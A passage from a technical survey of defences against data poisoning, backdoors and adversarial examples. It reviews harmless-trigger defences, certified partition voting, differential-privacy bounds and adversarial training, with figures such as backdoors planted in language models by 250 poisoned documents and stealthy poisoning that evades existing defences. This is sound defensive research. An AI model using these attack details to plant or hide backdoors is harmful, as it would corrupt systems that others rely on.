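Another approach is to train the model on poisoned examples that the defender creates. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping et al., 2021) adapts adversarial training, which normally prepares a model for altered inputs, to altered training data. The defender repeatedly creates poisoned examples aimed at the current model and adds them to the training batches, so that the model becomes less sensitive to them. This protected image classifiers against a variety of poisoning attacks. Geiping and co-authors believe the method can extend to attacks that haven't been invented yet, but this isn't guaranteed, and its success depends on how closely the simulated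 poison resembles real poison. Creating the poison also adds computation throughout training.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a defense in which the defender plants harmless backdoors in the model. The defender pairs each of four rare strings with a meaningless sequence of words and inserts each pair into 1% of the fine-tuning data. A model trained on this data tends to process the defender's triggers and the attacker's unknown trigger in overlapping ways. The defender then adds the harmless triggers to 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and trains the model to give the normal answers to them. Because of the overlap, the model also learns to ignore the attacker's trigger.

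In one test on Llama-2-7B, the attacker's trigger made 83.5% of the model's answers abusive. The defence reduced this to 0.9%, or two answers out of 218, and clean accuracy stayed at 54.6%. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.0% in a test that used a grammatical pattern as the trigger.

The table compares this defence and GradSentry with alternatives. All results are for Llama-2-7B with a rare word as the trigger. Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the two studies used different tasks and poisoned different shares of the data (10% for Zhao and colleagues, 20% for Kim and Lee).

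| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 99.45% → 0% | 63.25% → 62.35% | Zhao and colleagues |
| CUBE: groups similar examples and discards suspicious groups | 99.45% → 0% | 63.25% → 61.20% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ONION: deletes odd words from inputs, without retraining | 99.45% → 91.10% | 63.25% → 51.30% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Harmless triggers | 83.5% → 0.9% | 54.6% → 54.6% | Kim and Lee |
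| Fine-mixing: replaces half the weights with a clean model's, then fine-tunes | 83.5% → 10.1% | 54.6% → 53.7% | Kim and Lee |
| Further training on 128 clean examples | 83.5% → 80.3% | 54.6% → 49.5% | Kim and Lee |

Further training on clean examples barely helped in most of Kim and Lee's tests, but it removed a backdoor triggered by a particular writing style, cutting the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 1.8%.

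The defense depends heavily on the number of harmless triggers. With four triggers, every type of attack on a smaller model succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. With six, success rates ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual, including the attacker's trigger. With one harmless trigger, an attack based on sentence structure succeeded 99.1% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure these rates, and so can't tell whether four is the right number for their own model.

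### Easy targets and stealthy poison

Published success rates for attacks can be misleading as well. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen test image. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried eight times to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker could subtly alter 500 training images (1% of the total) and knew the clean training data and the training method.

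The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. Every attempt worked for 58.67% of the combinations, but fewer than 40% of attempts worked for another 17.44%. The hardest images to attack were those that a model trained on clean data classifies correctly from early in training and in almost every training run. Average success on these images fell to as low as 47.28% for some target classes, compared with 93.83% on images that the model often got wrong.

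Attackers who need one particular image misclassified may therefore have a harder time than the average suggests. The average understates the danger from attackers who can choose among many images, because they will pick an easy one. A defender with clean data can use the same measure to find the vulnerable images before any attack and give them extra protection.

Other attackers may balance the damage they do against the risk of detection, accepting less damage to escape notice. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on models that predict a number, such as those used in industrial quality control. The attacker can change many examples slightly, which is realistic when the data comes from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw. The attack got past existing defences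 even though it wasn't designed against any particular one.

In some cases the defended model performed worse than one with no defence. Most of these defences need an estimate of what share of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can harm the model whether or not there is an attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need this estimate. It assesses each example by how uncertain the model is about its prediction for that example, and it improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there was a lot of poisoned data.

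Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, provides a mathematical reason why some poison is so hard to see. He analyses kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples and serves as a simplified model of wide neural networks. A backdoor can leave a trace in the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. For a common measure of similarity, he shows that this trace is

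trace = (distance² / ℓ⁴) × effect²,

where distance is how far the poisoned examples lie from the input under attack, ℓ is the range over which the model treats inputs as similar, and effect is the change in the prediction. If the poison moves ten times closer and has the same effect, its trace shrinks to a hundredth. In neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack likewise began to succeed at smaller amounts of poison than it took to produce a visible trace.

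The result concerns curvature with respect to the input, so it doesn't refute GradSentry, which looks at gradients with respect to the weights. Granziol's remedy penalises models whose loss changes sharply with small changes to the input. In his experiments the penalty suppressed the backdoor, especially when the training images were also randomly cropped and flipped, but a stronger penalty always lowered test accuracy. Protection against poison that leaves no trace requires a method that doesn't depend on detecting it. One such method is to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote, so that a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes.

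## Proving how much poison a model can withstand

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a vote among separately trained models to certify individual predictions. Each certificate is the number of training examples an attacker could add or remove, whatever those examples contain, without changing the predicted class.

### One model per part

Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into k parts. For images, it adds up the pixel values of each image, divides the sum by k and uses the remainder as the part number. With k = 250, an image whose pixels add up to 400,003 goes into part 3. It then trains a separate model on each part. To classify a new image, it counts each model's prediction as a vote and picks the class with the most votes. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

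Each example's part number must depend only on that example. If the trainer assigned images to parts in turn, one extra image at the start would push every later image into a different part, and a single poisoned example could affect all k models. Training must also be repeatable, because the proof compares the actual models with the ones that clean data would have produced. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images within each part and fix the random seed for each model.

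Adding or removing one example changes one part and so at most one vote. In the worst case that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. The prediction therefore survives any m changes up to

m = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it wouldn't. The algorithm calculates this for every rival class and keeps the smallest result.

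Suppose a trainer splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into 250 parts of about 200 and trains a model on each. For one test image, 140 models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and 50 vote for other classes. The lead is 80, so adding or removing 40 images can at most tie the vote at 100 each, and "cat" still wins if it comes first in the order used to break ties. If "dog" comes first, the certificate is 39. A larger attack might still fail, because the proof assumes that a single example is always enough to change a model's vote.

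Altering an image can change two models' votes, because its pixel sum may change and move it from, say, part 3 to part 7, so that one model loses an example and another gains one. A certificate of 40 therefore covers only 20 altered images. Changing only an image's label doesn't affect its pixel sum, so the image stays in its part and only one vote is at risk.

### More parts or better models

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the models' vote classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least as large as the attack. With the training data split into 50 parts, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine added or removed training images. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they used 3,000 parts and certified at least half of the test images against 509 such changes. Each MNIST model trained on only about 20 digits and averaged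 49.54% accuracy, but the vote was 93.36% accurate.

Photographs are harder to classify with so few training examples. With 1,000 parts, the average CIFAR-10 model classified 23.20% of images correctly and the vote got 44.52% right, so the method failed on most images even without an attack. But the number of parts, k, can't be very small either, because even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate above k/2.

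*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates by training several models on each example. The method splits the data into k × d pieces and trains k × d models, each on d pieces. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models, but the trainer now knows which d models share a piece and can check how they vote.

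For example, suppose a piece reaches 16 models, of which nine vote for the winner, four for the runner-up and three for other classes. Poisoning that piece can shorten the winner's lead by two votes for each of the nine models and by one for each of the three, but the four already voting for the runner-up can't shorten it further. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 21 votes, while the older calculation would give 2 × 16 = 32. The certificate covers the worst case, in which the attacker picks the pieces with the highest totals.

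The table gives Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, including their own runs of the original method.

| Method | Models trained | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 10 changes | Certified accuracy, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation, k = 50 | 50 | 70.15% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation, k = 50, d = 32 | 1,600 | 70.44% | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, k = 250 | 250 | 55.84% | 44.31% | 34.01% |
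| Finite Aggregation, k = 250, d = 16 | 4,000 | 55.90% | 46.52% | 37.56% |

The example policy requires certificates against five poisoned images for at least half of the test set. The original method with k = 50 meets this requirement by certifying 58.07% of the test set, and Finite Aggregation raises this to 61.31%. However, the owner would have to accept a clean accuracy of about 70%, while ordinary classifiers exceed 90% on CIFAR-10.

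These percentages understate how well the models would do under any one attack, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose new poison for every test image. With a single poisoned example and k = 50, Wang and colleagues certified 67.85% of images individually, and proved that no single choice of poison could push overall accuracy below 68.79%.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves how votes are counted, not how the models are trained. In the cat example, the 50 votes for other classes do nothing to protect the result. In a run-off, every model votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. If 35 of those 50 models score "cat" higher, the final count is 175 to 75, and an attacker needs 50 changes instead of 40 to force a tie.

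A second round also gives the attacker more ways to win. They could eliminate "cat" in the first round by raising two other classes above it, or take votes from "dog" so that a third class reaches the run-off and beats "cat" there. The certificate is the smallest number of changes that any of these attacks might need. Combined with Finite Aggregation, the run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on CIFAR-10. In some cases, adding a run-off to the original method beat Finite Aggregation with about 1/32 of the training compute.

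Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation from a version that uses extra computation to improve the individual models. Most of the improvement seems to come from the better models, since adding the run-off gained at most 3.7 points.

Voting also works for models that return several possible answers. In conformal prediction, a model outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses a separate calibration dataset to set the threshold for including a class, and an attacker can poison that dataset too. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) splits both the training and calibration data into parts and includes a class only if enough of the separately calibrated sets contain it. The method can then certify that a limited amount of poison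 won't add classes to the final set or remove them.

### Bounding every weight the training could reach

All these methods replace one model with dozens or thousands of weaker ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model trained in the ordinary way. During training, it calculates a region that contains every set of weights the attacker could have caused. If every set of weights in the final region gives an input the same label, the attacker can't change that label.

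Write Θₜ for the region after step t, α for the step size and B for the number of examples in a batch. The update rule is

Θₜ = all values of w − (α / B) × (sum of the batch's gradients at w),

where w can be any point in Θₜ₋₁ and the batch can be any version of the real batch that the attacker could produce. The policy defines those versions. The attacker might replace up to m examples, remove up to m, or alter up to m by a limited amount each. The proof assumes that the attacker can't affect the starting weights, the order of the data or settings such as the step size.

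The exact region soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the simplest version keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each weight. In the two-word spam filter, suppose the gradient for "meeting" always lies between −4 and 4. Replacing one message in a batch of 100 changes the average gradient by at most 8/100, which moves the weight by at most 0.04 at a step size of 0.5. If clean training would have put the weight at −1.0, the poisoned weight lies between −1.04 and −0.96. At the next step, the gradients of the unpoisoned messages also become ranges, because they depend on a weight that is no longer known exactly.

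If the final range for "prize" were 1.3 to 1.7, a message containing it twice would score between 2.6 and 3.4, so it would go to the spam folder whatever the attacker did.

The ranges widen much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose a weight w lies between −1 and 1, its gradient is equal to w, and the step size is 0.5. Each update halves the weight, so after one step it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic subtracts half the gradient's range (also −1 to 1) from the weight's range and gives −1.5 to 1.5, because it doesn't account for the two rising and falling together. After ten steps, the true limits are about ±0.001 and the calculated ones are about ±58.

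Sosnin and colleagues also describe regions that record how weights depend on one another. These are tighter but require solving optimisation problems at every step, and for the most precise kind, no fast way to solve them is known. The evidence so far comes from small networks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) finds that these bounds become too loose to prove anything within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

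Sosnin and colleagues' method does cover a kind of attack that voting can't handle. If someone alters every training example slightly, as in the stealthy attack on industrial sensors, every part of the training data contains poison, so every vote is suspect. Their method can allow for changes to all the examples while limiting the size of each change.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

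Differential privacy limits how much a few training examples can change the probability of any training result, including a model that mislabels a certain image, so it also limits poisoning. Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this limit in 2019 to certify a model's overall accuracy, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026).

The limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Suppose clean training produces a model that mislabels some image with probability 1%. At ε = 2, and ignoring δ, one poisoned record can raise that to at most e² × 1%, or 7.4%. For two records the definition applies twice, which gives e⁴ × 1%, or 55%. Three records give 403%, so the bound no longer limits the probability. For 250 records the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, so the bound allows even a failure with a one-in-a-trillion chance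 under clean training to become certain. The δ allowance also grows, and if it starts at 0.00001, it exceeds 100% on its own at seven records.

Limiting the factor for 250 records to 7.4 would require ε = 2/250 = 0.008 for each record, far stricter than the example policy. This calculation applies to every algorithm that satisfies the definition, so it is pessimistic for particular ones. Rose and Oprea cite later work with tighter bounds for training that adds noise to gradients.

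The limit also depends on what counts as one record. If the privacy unit is everything a single person contributes, 250 documents from one person count as one change and the 7.4 limit holds. An attacker can avoid this limit by posting the documents from 250 accounts that the trainer treats as different people.

### Noise over the training set

A trainer can also randomise the training data itself. Earlier methods train many models on random samples of the data, or on copies with random noise added to every image, and take a vote. If clean and poisoned data lead to similar random training sets, the average vote can't differ much either. Rose and Oprea calculate certificates for many combinations of sampling and noise using f-divergences, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are.

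If 50 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and each model is trained on 100 images drawn at random, about 90.5% of the models get no poisoned images, 9.1% get one and 0.45% get two. Assuming that any poisoned image could change a model's vote, the attack can move a class's share of the vote by up to 9.5 percentage points. The winner may lose that much while the runner-up gains it, so only leads above 19 points are safe.

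Now suppose the attacker can move each poisoned image by an L2 distance of at most r, and the trainer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel. For a model that sees s poisoned images, one such divergence, the total variation distance, is at most

2Φ(r√s / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = r this is 0.38 for one poisoned image and 0.52 for two. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives a maximum shift of 3.7 points, so a lead of 7.4 points is enough.

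Backdoors are harder to rule out because the attacker also alters the test image, and every model receives the altered image. If the trigger can also have size r, s becomes s + 1 in the formula and the maximum shift rises to about 40 points. The trainer then needs more noise, which makes the images harder to learn from.

Rose and Oprea tested their certificates against RAB, an earlier method that adds noise without sampling. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, RAB certified nothing once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.5% of the data. Combining noise with sampling kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned. Noise helped only when the changes to each image were small. On MNIST, doubling the permitted change from 1 to 2 removed almost all the benefit over plain sampling. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain sampling only in tasks with two classes.

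The certificates also rest on estimates of how an unlimited number of models would vote. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and accepted a 0.1% chance of error in those estimates. Wang and colleagues object that such errors accumulate when a service keeps receiving new inputs. They also note that, against ten poisoned examples, earlier methods based on random sampling certified under 40% of CIFAR-10 images, while Deep Partition Aggregation, which has no random error, certified over 46%. However, dividing the data into parts can't give a stronger guarantee when there is a limit on how far each example may move.

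### Exact answers for flipped labels

Proofs become much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. This assumption is reasonable when, for example, an owner takes the photographs and pays strangers to label them. Levine and Feizi first train a network on all the images without labels to learn useful visual features, then divide only the labels among the k models. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and withstood 392 flipped labels for at least half of the test images.

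With 50 parts the corresponding figure was 25, the maximum for 50 voters. The models agreed almost completely, so only adding more models could enlarge the certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this limit by dropping the assumption that a single flipped label changes a model's vote. They calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the set of models whose votes an attacker could change with the fewest flips to alter the overall result.

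Suppose ten models vote between two classes and split eight to two, with ties going to the attacker. The attacker then has to change three models' votes. The older certificate is based on one flip per model, so it guarantees the result against two flips. If the three easiest models to change actually take 60, 80 and 100 flips, the attacker needs 240, and the result is guaranteed against 239.

Calculating those numbers exactly is usually impractical for neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves like kernel regression, in which the score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend only on the images, so flipping one label doesn't change what the others contribute. For example, with two classes labelled +1 and −1, a test image might score 0.9, with the largest contributions being 0.3 and 0.2. Flipping those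 two labels lowers the score by 0.6 and then by 0.4, to −0.1, so it takes two flips to change the prediction.

On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts certified this way than with 1,000 parts under the older certificate. A few models whose predictions are each hard to change can therefore provide a stronger guarantee than a much finer division of the data. But the exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks and doesn't cover added or altered images. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the weight bounds of Sosnin and colleagues, which are loose, as described above.

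### Why 250 documents would take 500 models

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to backdoor language models of every size they tested. A vote certificate against 250 added documents needs a lead of about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 separately trained models even if they all agree. If the winner got 60% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, it would take 1,250 models. Finite Aggregation and run-off elections don't lower the minimum of 500, because they rely on disagreement among the models and a unanimous vote has none.

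Judging by the figures in that study, the 13-billion-parameter models learned from about 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text into 500 parts would leave about 520 million tokens in each. At the same ratio of text to parameters, each part would be enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which would write far worse than the original. Training a full-sized model on each part wouldn't make up for the missing text, and every answer would require running all 500 models.

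A vote also certifies one choice from a fixed list of classes, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Models trained on different text will often split between equally good words. To certify a whole 100-token answer, the owner would need a lead of 500 votes at every token.

Fewer models would be enough if each could provably withstand several poisoned documents. With 20 models in full agreement, for example, changing any one model's vote would have to take at least 25 poisoned documents. None of the methods above provides such a proof for pretraining, because the exact certificates cover only flipped labels and the bounds on weights become useless after a few steps.

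Voting is more practical when a language model serves as a classifier. To sort e-mail, an owner could keep one pretrained model fixed and train 500 small classifiers on its outputs, each using a separate share of the labelled messages. Training them takes little compute, and the approach resembles Levine and Feizi's method for flipped labels. The certificate would cover poison in the labelled messages, but not in the text used for pretraining.

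## Adversarial training against manipulated inputs

In adversarial training, the trainer alters the training inputs to be as hard as possible for the current model, then trains the model on them with their correct labels. Researchers test the model's robustness with attacks rather than proofs, so the robust accuracies below are upper bounds.

### The worst loss within the radius

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace each example's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

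minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(w, x + δ, y) ],

where w is the weights, x an input, y its label and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training. If the worst loss for an input is small enough, no change within r can fool the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

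For a linear classifier, the inner problem is simple enough to solve by hand. A classifier with weights (2, −1) and an offset of −0.5 gives the input (0.5, 0.2) a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, correctly placing it in the positive class. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.12, the most harmful change lowers the first feature, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight, giving (0.38, 0.32). The score falls by 0.12 × (2 + 1) = 0.36, to −0.06, and the prediction flips. With a limit of 0.1 per feature, the score would fall exactly to zero.

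The trainer now updates the weights on (0.38, 0.32) instead of the original input. With the logistic loss from the spam filter and a step size of 0.5, one update gives weights of about (2.10, −0.92) and an offset of −0.24. The original input then scores 0.62 and its worst altered version scores 0.26, so the attack fails.

If an attacker can change each input feature by up to r, a linear classifier's worst-case score is its ordinary score minus r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Each nonzero weight therefore lowers the worst-case score, so adversarial training shrinks the weights of features that aren't informative enough to offset this reduction.

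### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network, the most harmful direction changes as the input moves, so the trainer has to search for the worst input in small steps. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for an image:

1. Start from a random point within r of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and move each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
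3. Move any value that is now more than r from the original back to the limit. (This is the projection.) Keep all values in the valid range for colours.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the model's weights on the altered image, with its correct label.

Suppose a colour value is 100, the radius is 8, the step is 2 and the random start is 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value moves back to 106.

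The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because each colour value can change by up to r, regardless of how much the others change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size r from the original image. For the linear classifier above, that step finds the exact worst case.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the perturbation that most increases a network's loss. To see how close it gets, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjecture that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they concede that isolated worse points might exist.

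The theory behind the weight update has a similar gap. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that a small enough update on the worst input reduces the worst-case loss. However, the theorem requires a smooth loss and the exact worst input, and adversarial training of a network has neither. In practice, the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained on images altered by seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step had size 2, and no pixel value could change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The model classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

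### Radius, steps and network size

The radius should come from the policy. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network trained at r = 0.3 (with pixels from 0 to 1) dropped sharply just beyond that radius. Training also cannot protect against arbitrarily large changes. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

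The steps should be long enough in total to reach the worst input from any starting point. At r = 8, a value that starts at one limit has to move 16 to reach the other. Seven steps of 2 cover only 14. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2, which is enough. Each attack step needs another gradient, so with seven steps the trainer computes eight gradients per update instead of one.

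A robust network also has to be larger. It must assign the same class to every point in a box around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, they assigned every input to the same class, although networks of that size could learn the task from clean data.

### Weighing clean against robust error

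Training on altered images usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give the model's owner a way to control this loss. They divide robust error into images the model gets wrong without any attack and images it gets right but an attacker can push across a nearby class boundary. One of their CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%, so the first kind of error affected 15.08% of the images and the second 28.31%.

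Their method, TRADES, minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β × [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of the gap between f(x′) and f(x) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the model if its prediction changes under attack, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The second term doesn't involve the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. At the clean image, the difference between the two predictions is zero and so is its gradient, so the attack has to start from a tiny random change.

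*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) expresses the gap between a model's predictions on clean and attacked inputs as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a model gives a cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the gap is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. The total loss is the clean loss plus β times the gap, which is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6. With β = 6, nearly all of the loss comes from the gap, so the update mostly makes the two predictions more alike.

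The table shows what Zhang and colleagues found when they varied β for a small network on CIFAR-10, with r = 0.031 (about 8/255).

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1 point and reduced clean accuracy by 2. The best value depends on the task. On MNIST, which is easier, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

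### Collapse under one-step attacks

Adversarial training with one attack step instead of seven needs only two gradient computations per update, but it can fail to make a network robust. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using a single attack step of 8/255 from the original image. The network had 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts.

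This collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, is sudden. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which it happened around the 13th pass through the data. Test accuracy under ten-step PGD fell sharply, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose sharply. Someone watching only the one-step accuracy would think the model had improved. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network learns to defeat the one-step attack by distorting its own gradient so that it no longer points towards harmful changes.

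A random start can prevent the collapse. One step of size 8 from the original image moves nearly every colour value by exactly 8, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. With a random start and a step of 10, a value that starts 5 below its original level can end 5 above it, and one that starts at its original level can end at the limit of 8 above. Training then includes changes of many sizes. Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% robust accuracy this way. With a step of 16, every value ends at one of the limits wherever it starts, and robust accuracy fell to 0.00%.

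"Fast Is Better than Free" concludes that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but in its own results seven-step PGD reached a higher robust accuracy, 50.69%, with the same training speed-ups. The paper also recommends testing the model against PGD on a small batch during training and stopping when accuracy drops. With a step size of 16/255, this preserved a robust accuracy of 40.38%, but clean accuracy was only 70.93% because training had ended early.

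*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists further remedies, including N-FGSM, which starts from stronger noise and skips the projection, and GradAlign, which trains the network to have similar gradients at clean and altered images. These remedies can still fail at large radii. In CIFAR-100 tests in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM stayed within about one point of ten-step PGD at three radii but fell to 0.00% at the largest, where PGD kept 4.13%. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to show whether newer one-step methods avoid the collapse.

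### Robust overfitting and hidden gradients

Robust overfitting develops gradually, even when training uses multi-step attacks. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks partway through training and then declines. Clean test accuracy may keep improving during this decline, so the trainer needs to run a multi-step attack on held-out images at regular intervals and keep the weights from the peak. More training data also helps, because the network is less able to memorise individual images.

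A third failure is a model that seems robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Suppose the linear classifier above returned +1 or −1 instead of a score. At the input (0.5, 0.2), a tiny change wouldn't affect the output, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to follow. But the change of 0.12 per feature would still flip the prediction. Zhang and colleagues list five published CIFAR-10 defences that hid their gradients in some way. Attacks designed to get around this reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

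Comparing several attacks can reveal the problem. Attacks with more steps should lower accuracy more, as they did for Mądry and colleagues' model. Attacks that use the model's own gradients should also beat attacks built on another network. Seven-step PGD cut that model's accuracy to 50.0% using its own gradients, but only to 64.2% using those of a separately trained copy. If the copy's gradients had worked better, the model's own would have been suspect. Established methods need this check too, since later work covered in *Auto-ART* (2026) found that TRADES can hide gradients under certain settings.

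### What raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, RobustBench uses that result instead. The table gives some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. The first model is by Mądry and colleagues, the second is by Zhang and colleagues, and the last is the best from Bartoldson and colleagues. WideResNets are a family of image classifiers, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width.

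| Year | Network | Images added to the 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
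| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two entries from 2020 both come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* and use the same network. Extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost 9 points. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, from 2021, compares networks of different sizes, each trained with 100 million generated images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small 18-layer network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

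Image quality also matters. The 2023 model scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 model with a network of the same depth and width, although it used half as many generated images. Those images came from better diffusion models (systems that generate images by gradually removing noise).

The example policy for CIFAR-10 allows failure on 40% of test images, so it requires a robust accuracy of at least 60%. The best model on the leaderboard trained with only the 50,000 original images reaches 58.09%. An owner who wants to meet the policy with these methods will have to collect or generate more images.

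Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Images of lower quality increase both B and E. With good images, the fit recommends growing N and D at about the same rate, so a budget 100 times larger should pay for a network about 10 times larger and about 10 times as many images.

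By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its data. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images, and got 71.59%. They reached the 73.71% by using more computing. A model they trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

### Why the record has stood since 2024

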